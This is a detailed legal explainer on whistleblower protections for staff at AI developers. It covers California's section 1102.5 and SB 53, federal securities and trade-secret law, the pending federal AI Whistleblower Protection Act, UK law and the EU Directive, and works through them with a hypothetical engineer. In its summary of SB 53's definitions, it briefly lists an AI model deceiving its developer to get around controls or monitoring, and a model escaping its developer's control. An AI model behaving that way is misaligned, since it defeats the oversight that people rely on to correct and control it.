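US and British law override confidentiality agreements for some reports of wrongdoing, and some laws also punish employers that dismiss the person who made the report. The United States has no single law for whistleblowers at private companies. Congress has instead passed laws for particular subjects, such as meat safety, tax evasion and airline safety, but not AI. Stephen Kohn, the lawyer for the OpenAI whistleblowers, counted about 60 of these laws in June 2024, according to TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*. An AI worker has to piece together protection from state law, federal laws on other subjects and court decisions.

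### The three tests

Most whistleblower laws apply three tests: what the employee reported, who received the report, and what she believed when she made it.

An employee usually has to report a breach of the law to be protected, though some statutes also cover serious dangers. She is usually protected if she reports to a manager or a government agency, but rarely if she goes to a newspaper. Many laws require "reasonable cause to believe", which means that the facts she knew would have led a sensible person in her position to suspect the same thing. She keeps her protection if an investigation later clears the company, but loses it if she made the accusation up or ignored evidence that plainly contradicted it.

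A report generally has to pass all three tests, so an engineer who tells the right agency about a danger that breaks no law may still have no protection.

Laws also differ in what they protect an employee from. Some forbid dismissal and other retaliation, while others only prevent a lawsuit or prosecution, so an employee who is safe from a lawsuit can still lose her job.

### California's law against retaliation

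LawAI considers section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important existing protection for staff at leading AI companies, most of which have their headquarters in the state. The section forbids retaliation against employees who report something they have reasonable cause to believe violates a state or federal statute, or a local, state or federal regulation. The text published by FindLaw covers reports to government and law enforcement agencies, anyone with authority over the employee, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

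The law protects safety staff even when reporting problems is part of their job, so a company can't argue that a safety tester was only doing her usual work. It also forbids punishing an employee because the employer thinks she may make a report in future, and it protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity.

In court, the employee must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons, according to Tofigh Law's *Section § 1101*. Suppose a company dismisses an engineer who emailed evidence of a crime to a regulator, and says she broke its rule on external email. If colleagues who broke the rule for other reasons received only a warning, the company would struggle to meet that standard.

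An employee who wins can recover damages and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. A 2020 change in the law also lets her recover her lawyer's fees (Seyfarth Shaw, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*, 2025). The penalty is tiny compared with the equity many AI researchers hold, so the damages matter more. The prospect of recovering fees makes it easier to find a lawyer.

The section protects employees, so a self-employed consultant would probably not be covered. But it treats a company that uses workers from a labour supplier as an employer, so an agency worker at an AI laboratory could have a claim against the laboratory.

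A serious weakness of the section is that it does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of "trade secret information". Read literally, this lets a company dismiss an employee for giving an agency a document containing trade secrets, even if the document proved a crime. A court might read the exception more narrowly, because otherwise a company could defeat the law by keeping the evidence secret, but an employee can't count on that.

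The section's effect on contracts is also uncertain. It forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents protected reports. LawAI thinks the same words in another California bill would probably not cover a confidentiality agreement with one individual. A standard agreement that every employee signs looks more like a policy.

### Immunity for disclosing a trade secret

Federal law gives more protection to employees who disclose trade secrets. In 2016 Congress added section 1833(b) to Title 18 of the United States Code, which grants immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law. According to the official text in govinfo's *Economic espionage*, the employee must disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official or to an attorney, and "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also include the secret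 in a court filing under seal, which keeps it from the public. If she sues her employer for retaliation, she can use the secret in that case too, as long as she files it under seal and discloses it only when the court orders.

The immunity covers any individual, including a contractor. When a contract with an employee, contractor or consultant governs confidential information, the employer must mention the immunity in it or refer to the employer's policy on reporting suspected violations. An employer that does neither can still sue, but it cannot claim its lawyers' fees or exemplary damages (extra damages meant as punishment).

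Staff may still not know about the immunity. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an AI employee who said in an anonymous survey that they believed using government channels would have breached their confidentiality agreements. This one answer doesn't show how common the belief is.

Section 1833(b) does not forbid an employer from dismissing the person who made the report, and it does not mention claims for breach of contract. It also covers reports to US officials but not foreign ones, so a researcher who sent a secret document to the British government's AI Security Institute could not rely on it.

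Under federal law, an engineer who sends the state attorney general a secret document that points to a crime is immune from a trade secret lawsuit. But California's trade secret exception might still let the company dismiss her for sending it.

### Reports about fraud on investors

Securities laws protect investors, so they help an AI worker only if the safety problem also involves fraud or false statements to investors.

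The SEC's Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). The rule makes an exception for information covered by a lawyer's duty to a client. An employee who contacts the SEC can also deal with its staff directly, without the consent of her company's lawyers.

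The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. LawAI notes that the SEC often brings charges over agreements that merely lack an exception for reports to the SEC. The OpenAI whistleblowers relied on the rule in their 2024 complaint. Some lawyers doubt that the SEC had the power to write a rule that binds everyone, but a federal court in New York rejected that argument, according to The National Law Review. The SEC enforces the rule, and any penalty goes to the government rather than to the employee.

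Two other laws give the employee a claim against her employer. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected securities violations or certain kinds of fraud to a supervisor or the government. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the US Supreme Court extended this protection to employees of a listed company's contractors. An employee who wins can get her job back, with lost pay and compensation for other losses. She cannot waive these rights by contract, and an arbitration clause signed before the dispute cannot keep her claim out of court.

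The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provides larger payments than Sarbanes-Oxley but protects fewer people from retaliation. An employee who wins a retaliation claim can recover double her lost pay, and a whistleblower whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive between 10 and 30 percent of what the SEC collects. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Someone fired for reporting a fraud only to her manager therefore has no claim under Dodd-Frank, though she may have one under Sarbanes-Oxley.

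A stock market listing can therefore give a developer's staff more legal protection. Google's parent company and Meta have been listed for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI was still private in September 2026. Dodd-Frank can also apply to private companies, because they sell shares to investors.

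Securities law is limited as a safety tool because it depends on what the company has told investors. Wilson and colleagues point out that if a company made no public safety commitments, its staff would have nothing false to report, however dangerous its models were. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, raise a similar objection to protecting only reports that a company broke its own safety policy, which is that such a law would discourage companies from adopting strict policies.

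These cases can also be slow. Employees file Sarbanes-Oxley complaints with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor. OSHA also handles complaints under the aviation whistleblower law, and Wilson and colleagues report that the agency took nearly four years to investigate one from a Boeing employee. Sarbanes-Oxley at least lets an employee take her claim to federal court if she has no final decision after 180 days.

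### The right to protest together

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. They can speak to colleagues, the labour board or the press, a much wider range of recipients than the whistleblower laws allow. But the Act excludes independent contractors, supervisors and managers, and a senior researcher who directs other people's work may count as a supervisor.

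Protection here depends more on what employees discuss than on whom they tell. Researchers who jointly protest about their hours before a product launch would probably be protected. A lone researcher who warns a newspaper that a model could help hackers attack a power grid probably wouldn't be, because she is neither acting with colleagues nor discussing working conditions. A joint complaint that managers allow too little time for safety tests falls in between.

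An employer may answer such claims by citing its security rules. Google did so after dismissing several employees in 2019, including Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer who had created a pop-up reminding colleagues of their right to discuss workplace issues. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, accused Google of applying its security policy "selectively and disparately" to people engaged in protected activity, according to CBS News' *Google illegally fired two employees pushing for workplace rights, regulators say*. Google denied this and said the employees had abused their access to internal systems. The board's complaint was an accusation, not a ruling, but it shows that a company can face a legal claim if it enforces a genuine security rule only against critics.

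The National Labor Relations Board can order a company to reinstate workers and give them back pay. It cannot award punitive damages and generally cannot hold executives personally liable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk’s SpaceX illegally fired workers who criticized him, NLRB alleges* (2024). The article covers eight SpaceX employees dismissed after an open letter about Musk's behaviour. A complaint goes first to an agency judge, then to the board and possibly to a federal court, so a worker may wait a long time for either remedy.

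### Dangers that break no law

None of these US laws clearly protects an engineer who warns an agency about a dangerous model that her company is legally allowed to release. LawAI regards this as the most important gap in California's statute. The gap affects AI workers more than people in older industries because few binding rules limit what an AI model may be capable of. An airline mechanic who finds a dangerous fault can usually point to an aviation rule.

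Some US laws protect employees who report a danger even if no law has been broken. Bullock and Arnold cite a federal law that protects railway workers who report a "hazardous safety or security condition". Federal government employees can report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and Illinois applies a similar test to employees generally. Wilson and colleagues add that New York protects reports of serious risks to the public. A developer's employee in Chicago might therefore be protected when a colleague in San Francisco who gave the same warning would not be.

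California protects employees who report unsafe working conditions even when no law has been broken, according to a staff notice from CSUDH, a state university. But this would not help someone whose company's model endangers the public but breaks no law. SB 53, California's 2025 AI law, fills part of this gap for staff who work on critical safety risks (Luskin, 2025, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*).

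Courts in most states, including California, also recognize a "public policy exception", which bars employers from dismissing someone for a reason that conflicts with an important public interest. Kohn told TechTarget that the exception should cover an AI developer with a valid concern about a catastrophe, even without proof that anyone broke the law. But Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, said federal law would give an employee little protection unless the concern fitted an existing statute, such as one against securities fraud.

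The two lawyers were discussing different sources of law, so both could be right. But Wilson and colleagues report that courts applying the public policy exception have required whistleblowers to identify a specific statutory violation, which makes Kohn's view look optimistic. An employee would also have to risk her job before finding out whether a court agreed with Kohn.

One way round the problem is to describe a safety concern as a warning about future illegal acts. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, did this when he sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court in June 2026. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* quotes his claim that the company's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination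 to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Neither company immediately commented.

If the case reaches judgment, the court may have to decide how definite a future violation must be. Section 1102.5 covers information that "discloses a violation", which fits a past violation better than a predicted one. Kim also alleges that his supervisor misrepresented figures to avoid an audit required under European Union rules, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*. That accusation is more specific, but section 1102.5 mentions only local, state and federal law, so a breach of European rules would count only if it also broke American law.

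### One test report and five possible recipients

Suppose an engineer employed in San Francisco has an internal test report showing that her company's new model can break into hospital computer systems with little human help. The company plans to release the model next week. She had permission to read the report, and she has signed an ordinary confidentiality agreement.

In one version of the case, she knows of no law that the company is breaking. In the other, the company has told investors in writing that its tests found no such ability, and she reasonably suspects fraud. Without SB 53, her position under general law would be roughly as follows.

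| Recipient | Danger only | Danger and suspected fraud on investors | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | No clear protection from dismissal, though telling the manager would rarely breach confidentiality | Protected by section 1102.5, and by Sarbanes-Oxley if the company is listed | Whether the public policy exception covers a warning about danger alone |
| California attorney general | Not protected by section 1102.5 or the trade secret immunity | Protected by section 1102.5; immune from trade secret claims if she reports in confidence | Whether she loses section 1102.5 protection by including a trade secret |
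| SEC | Outside the securities rules | Protected by Rule 21F-17 and Dodd-Frank, and by Sarbanes-Oxley if the company is listed; the trade secret immunity also applies | Whether the false statement mattered enough to investors |
| Outside safety organisation | Not protected, unless the company allowed her to share the report | Generally not protected | Whether sending it through the organisation to an official counts as an indirect report |
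| Reporter | Not protected | Generally not protected | Whether the public policy exception could ever cover the press |

The suspected fraud matters most when she reports to a government body. If she suspected only a danger to hospitals, she would have no clear protection, even if she went to the attorney general, whose office runs a whistleblower hotline. Suspecting fraud as well gives her protection under several laws, although the danger is the same.

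The SEC may not be the best body to deal with that danger, because its staff investigate whether companies misled investors and don't have the job of stopping unsafe releases. She could also report to the attorney general, but she would have to explain which law she thinks the company has broken.

An outside safety organisation may understand the report better than either agency, but it is not a government body and has no authority over her as an employee. If the company has hired the organisation to test the model, she may be free to share the report, but only as far as her employer permits. Such permission can be disputed. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said the company had objected to his contact with outside safety groups, while OpenAI said he had mishandled sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to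 safety* (2026).

Going to a reporter carries the greatest legal risk. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two Boeing auditors who had spoken to a newspaper about the company's internal controls. The constitutional right to free speech wouldn't protect an employee against a private employer, because it restricts the government. The trade secret immunity doesn't cover disclosures to the press either.

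Before choosing any of them, she could show the report to her own lawyer to find out whether a danger that seems lawful to her involves a violation of the law. The trade secret immunity covers disclosures to attorneys as well as officials, including those made to investigate a suspected violation.

### Copying and keeping documents

Permission to disclose information does not automatically include permission to copy the document that contains it. The immunity in section 1833(b) covers the "disclosure" of a trade secret and expressly does not excuse unlawful access. The engineer would be in a much better position if she had opened the report with her normal account than if she had borrowed a colleague's password.

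How much an employee takes also matters. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), a whistleblower had copied almost eleven gigabytes of her employer's files. She argued before the same appeals court that public policy should excuse her because she was gathering evidence of fraud against the government. The court upheld the company's claim for breach of her confidentiality agreement because she had copied far more than she could justify. It left open whether public policy might excuse someone who copied only relevant documents.

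Even giving documents to a lawyer can lead to a lawsuit. The insurer Unum sued an employee, Timothy Loftus, who had taken company documents and given them to his attorney. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case under the new immunity, because Loftus first had to provide evidence that he met its conditions. An employee may therefore have to pay to defend a lawsuit even if the immunity eventually protects her.

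The engineer may not need to take the whole report. Wilson and colleagues point out that the methods of a safety test might be trade secrets even if the results are not. She could tell the authorities in her own words what the model did, leaving out the test questions and details of the company's software. She could also give them the report's title and date, so that investigators could demand the original from the company. This would reduce her legal risk, but investigators would have less evidence at the start, and she would have to trust the company not to destroy the report.

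### Staff at London laboratories

British law is closer to what AI whistleblowers have asked for, because it protects reports of danger even when nobody has broken the law. To be protected under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, a worker at a London laboratory such as Google DeepMind must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm, including danger to anyone's health or safety. The Act covers agency workers and some contractors as well as employees. Any part of a confidentiality agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure is void, and an employment tribunal can award unlimited compensation.

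If the engineer in the example worked in London, she could therefore warn her manager on the basis of the danger alone. She could also go to a regulator on an official list, but only about matters that regulator covers, and Britain has no general AI regulator. The conditions are stricter for going to a safety organisation or a reporter. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in the circumstances. Normally she must also have raised the matter with her employer or a listed regulator first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The Act drops this last condition for exceptionally serious failures. A model that can break into hospital systems might qualify, but a tribunal would decide only after she had spoken out.

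## What do the laws written for AI whistleblowers add?

Under the general laws, an engineer in California who warns about a dangerous model usually has to point to a law that her employer is breaking. California narrowed this gap on 1 January 2026, when its AI law, SB 53, took effect. A bill in Congress would narrow it further nationwide. Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act.

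### Whom SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to publish information about them and report serious incidents. It also adds a chapter on whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code. The bill applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies.

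The computing threshold of 10^26 operations is high enough that Mistral's Large 4, despite its size, probably falls below it. Mistral trained the model for two months on roughly 4,000 processors. Each would have had to average about 4.8 quadrillion operations a second to reach the threshold, considerably more than such chips usually sustain in training.

In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI also met the revenue test. xAI probably meets it now too, because it belongs to SpaceX, whose revenue also counts. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use, so an employee at another company may have trouble finding out whether the law applies to her employer.

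The strongest protection is for a covered employee, whom the statute defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and this leads to death, injury or damage to property.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm.
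- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many employees this definition covers. LawAI points out that the list includes theft of weights, so a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security. That would cover staff who investigate insider threats as well as those who test models. A narrow reading might include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide.

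An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties could have less protection than a colleague on the safety team for reporting the same danger. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The law also excludes contractors, unless a court treats a long-term, full-time contractor as an employee. It excludes the staff of outside organisations that test models for a developer as well.

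Employees who are not covered still have section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, and SB 53 gives them more violations to report. A frontier developer now breaks state law if it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or fails to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. A large frontier developer also breaks the law if it does not follow its own published safety framework. Any employee, whatever their job, can report these violations to a government agency. But the company still decides how strict its framework is, and violations are hard to establish if the framework is vague.

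### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A covered employee can also report a danger that breaks no law, if she has reasonable cause to believe that it is specific and substantial and results from a catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and must involve a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

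The model must contribute to the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The law excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information already available elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

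LawAI regards the 50-person threshold as unprecedented and hard to apply. New York's general law protects reports of serious harm to even one person. An employee also can't calculate how many people a new kind of model might hurt. The single-incident rule could exclude a model that contributes to hundreds of deaths at different times and places. Many ordinary harms fall outside the definition for the same reason. Someone who reports that a chatbot endangers children, for example, would usually have to show that the company is breaking a law to be protected.

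The definition also creates a problem for the engineer with the test report on hospital break-ins. She is almost certainly a covered employee because she tests models for dangers, and an attack on a hospital network could plausibly injure more than 50 patients. But the statute counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. LawAI reads this as excluding any attack that a person directs, however large.

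Her report shows that the model needs "little" human help, but still some, so the company could argue that a criminal using the model would be directing it. She could answer that someone who types one instruction and walks away is not supervising it. Her position would be simpler if the report were about biological weapons, because that part of the definition applies even when a person is in charge throughout.

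### Where a covered employee can report

SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not define "federal authority". LawAI thinks the term is broad but might not include members of Congress.

The Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives incident reports from companies, is missing from this list. Employees can report violations to it under section 1102.5, but that law does not protect them for reporting a danger that is not a violation. SB 53 also requires the office to accept incident reports from members of the public. A contractor or outside tester could report this way, but the law does not protect them from losing work for it.

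Protecting whistleblowers does not guarantee that anyone will act on their reports. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change course. The attorney general may pass a report on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. If the hospital engineer reports a week before release, she may keep her job, but the company may still release the model on schedule.

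Employee reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. This should give lawmakers an official indication of how often employees use SB 53 but will reveal little about individual cases.

### Contracts and trade secrets

Section 1102.5 might not apply to a confidentiality agreement with one person, but SB 53 explicitly covers contracts. It forbids a frontier developer from entering into or enforcing a contract that stops a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules to a permitted recipient. Because the ban includes enforcement, it also protects people who signed such a contract before 2026.

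The ban is weaker for other violations of law. The developer may not "enter into" a contract that blocks a covered employee from making a report under section 1102.5, but this part of SB 53 does not mention enforcing an existing contract.

Unlike section 1102.5, the new protection also has no exception for trade secrets. A covered employee who includes a secret test result in her report of a catastrophic danger therefore has a better argument against dismissal than an employee who relies on section 1102.5 alone. SB 53 does not expressly allow her to copy documents or keep them at home, so the older cases about employees who took too many documents still matter.

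Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, through notices at work or once a year in writing. This could help staff who wrongly believe their confidentiality agreement forbids them from contacting the government.

### The anonymous internal channel

A large frontier developer must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. It must send the person who made the report a monthly update on the investigation and what the company has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that officers and directors do not receive reports that accuse them of wrongdoing.

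The quarterly rule prevents a middle manager from suppressing a complaint indefinitely, but three months is a long time at a company that may release several models in a year. LawAI also warns that companies can probably identify who made a report, especially if only a small group can use the channel, and that the law does not explicitly forbid them from trying.

An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that her information indicates a danger, but she can sue for retaliation only if she meets the stricter standard of "reasonable cause to believe" it. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel as the law intends, be identified, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company dismissed her. Companies run these channels differently, and some don't open them to all staff.

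### Remedies in California

The burden of proof is the same as under section 1102.5, and a successful plaintiff can likewise recover damages and her lawyer's fees.

She can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could keep her in her job while the case continues. The judge must consider whether punishing her would frighten other covered employees into silence. If granted, the injunction stays in force during an appeal, though the company may still discipline her for unrelated conduct. For someone whose equity vests monthly, keeping the job during a long lawsuit could be worth more than compensation at the end.

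The state's penalty for retaliation remains up to $10,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, brings in that much every ten and a half minutes or so. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million when such a company breaks the law's transparency rules. A private lawsuit therefore deters retaliation more than the fine does.

### The bill in Congress

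Senator Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S.1792, on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R.3460. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It has no minimum for revenue or computing power, so it would also protect staff at small developers and at many businesses that only use AI.

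The bill would protect reports on three subjects:

- A violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI.
- A failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.
- A lapse in security that could let someone acquire leading AI technology by theft or other means.

The last of these would protect someone who warns about insider threats. If a security engineer told a federal agency that hundreds of colleagues could copy her company's weights unnoticed, she would not have to show that anyone had taken them or that the company had broken a law. Under SB 53, she would need to connect the weakness to a catastrophic risk or a legal violation.

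Permitted recipients include the attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, and a colleague who the whistleblower reasonably believes can act on the problem. The whistleblower need only reasonably believe that the conduct fits one of the three descriptions.

Someone who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, she could sue the employer in federal court and have a jury trial. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force her into arbitration first.

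The bill's deadlines could keep some employees out of court. An employee can sue up to six years after the retaliation or three years after learning of it, with a maximum of ten years. But the bill applies the procedure of the aviation whistleblower law to complaints to the Department of Labor, and that law gives an employee only 90 days to complain. Unless Congress changes the text, an engineer who spends four months looking for a lawyer could be too late to complain and therefore unable to sue.

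Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November 2026 that the bill was still pending. In late September, Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Grassley will therefore lose his committee chairmanship, but the bill's Democratic sponsors could take it up.

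### How good is the federal bill?

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI found that the bill met almost all of their criteria for a good law. They most valued its protection for warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken. They argued that it would place almost no burden on companies, since it would not delay a product or prescribe any safety practice. They also approved of allowing outside reports only to officials, which protects trade secrets.

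They cited the SEC's programme, which had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, as evidence that such laws produce useful information. The AI bill would protect people who already want to speak, but it offers no financial reward for doing so, which makes the SEC's programme weaker support than it appears.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, also wants Congress to pass the bill, but listed more gaps in it. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), AIWI's joint analysis with the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, first criticises the bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond". The phrase would require a whistleblower to show both a danger and a poor response to it, a test that no other federal whistleblower law contains. An employer could cite any response, however superficial,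 as a defence.

This is less severe because the employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, not proof. But an engineer who discovers a danger in the morning and tells her manager in the afternoon has given the company no chance to respond, so she has no failure to report yet. Read literally, the bill might protect her second warning but not her first. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, would solve this problem.

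The bill also leaves a gap for outside evaluators. A researcher at an independent testing organisation may see a developer leave bad results out of a report to regulators. The developer is neither her employer nor her client, so if it pressed her organisation to remove her from the project, the bill would probably give her no claim against the developer. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Congress has previously done something similar for the staff of federal contractors.

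The bill also covers violations of federal law but not state law. The main US rules written for frontier models are state laws, so this part of the bill would not protect an employee who reports that her company broke SB 53. She could try to describe the breach as an inadequate response to a danger, but a late or incomplete incident report might not qualify.

Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to mention equity, because courts disagree about whether back pay includes it. They cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Suppose such an engineer loses a year's pay:

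| What back pay includes | One year's loss | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Cash only | $240,000 to $312,000 | $479,000 to $624,000 |
| Cash and equity | $557,000 | $1,114,000 |

If back pay covered only cash, the double payment might do little more than replace what she had lost. It would not make up for any later rise in the shares' value.

Other suggestions address workers' fear of speaking up. Many AI researchers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, and the bill does not mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose letting these workers stay in the country while their complaints are pending. They would also ban contracts that discourage reporting, as the SEC's rule does.

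They would also presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company proves otherwise. Sayidali and colleagues describe a case from January 2026 in which OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. In such a dispute, a presumption would require the company to produce its evidence first, without deciding who is right. This helps an employee who no longer has access to internal records.

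### Which recipients gain protection?

If the hospital engineer knew only of a danger, general law gave her no clear protection, whoever she told. The new laws would change her position with three of the five recipients. The table applies if the danger meets SB 53's definition and, for the federal bill, if she also reasonably believes the company has failed to respond appropriately.

| Recipient | SB 53 | Federal bill, if enacted |
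|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected |
| California attorney general | Protected | Unsettled, because the bill does not specify whether "law enforcement agency" includes state ones |
| SEC | Protected, as a federal authority | Protected, as a regulatory agency |
| Outside safety organisation | Not protected | Not protected |
| Reporter | Not protected | Not protected |

Neither law requires the employee to choose an agency with the right expertise, but a federal cybersecurity agency would be more useful than the SEC and should also count as a federal authority under SB 53.

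SB 53 also helps her if she suspects that the company lied about the test. It makes a false statement about catastrophic risk illegal under state law even if no investor relied on it, so she can report the lie without having to present a safety problem as securities fraud.

Neither law protects her if she goes to the press, even if officials have ignored her and the release is a day away. Gitau and colleagues would add protection for going public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. They concede that no US law allows this directly, though laws in other countries do.

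### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the Directive to breaches of that Act. Before then, someone who reported a breach of the AI Act could rely on the Directive only if the same facts involved a field it already covered, such as product safety or data protection. On the same date, the European Commission gained its powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

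The Directive covers employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants, shareholders, and people who work for a company's suppliers. An evaluator whose organisation tests a model under contract would probably qualify. The Directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer at work because of a report. SB 53 has no such rule, and LawAI thinks this could deter people from reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI.

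The Directive protects a whistleblower only if she has reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. If she shows that she suffered harm after making a report, the employer must prove it had another reason for its action. She may disclose a trade secret if she reasonably believes this is necessary to reveal the breach, and no contract can take these rights away. Because the Directive works through national laws, the courts, penalties and compensation differ from country to country.

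Unlike SB 53, the Directive doesn't protect reports of danger unless they concern a breach of the law. The AI Act narrows this difference in practice because it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a dangerous test result may be breaking the law. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

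The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language, and a secure inbox lets the office ask further questions without learning who they are. Gitau and colleagues call it the world's first whistleblowing channel to specialise in AI. Two of them, Karl Koch and Abra Ganz, advised the office on the tool. The Directive gives people who report to an EU body the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

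EU law also goes furthest on public disclosure. A person who goes public keeps her protection if she first reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She can go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe the breach may create an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. She can also do so if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because evidence might be destroyed.

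If the hospital engineer worked in Paris and the model was due for release next week, she could argue that the danger was imminent and give her findings to a reporter. In San Francisco, she could lose her job for doing the same and have no remedy. Even in France, sending the report privately to a safety organisation is less clearly protected, because it is neither an authority nor the public.

An American employee can also use the AI Office's tool, but the Directive would not normally apply to a job in California, and the US immunity for trade secrets does not cover disclosures to foreign officials. Her protection would depend mainly on staying anonymous.

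### Other states

LawAI points out that New York's general whistleblower law, which protects warnings of serious danger to the public, also covers contractors. The state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, concerns safety plans and incident reports. The version the legislature passed in 2025 had no whistleblower chapter, so workers in New York rely mainly on the general law. They can use it to report breaches of the RAISE Act once the act takes effect in January 2027.

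Illinois passed a frontier AI law in 2026, but the state's general whistleblower law already protects staff who report a public danger, without a threshold of 50 victims.

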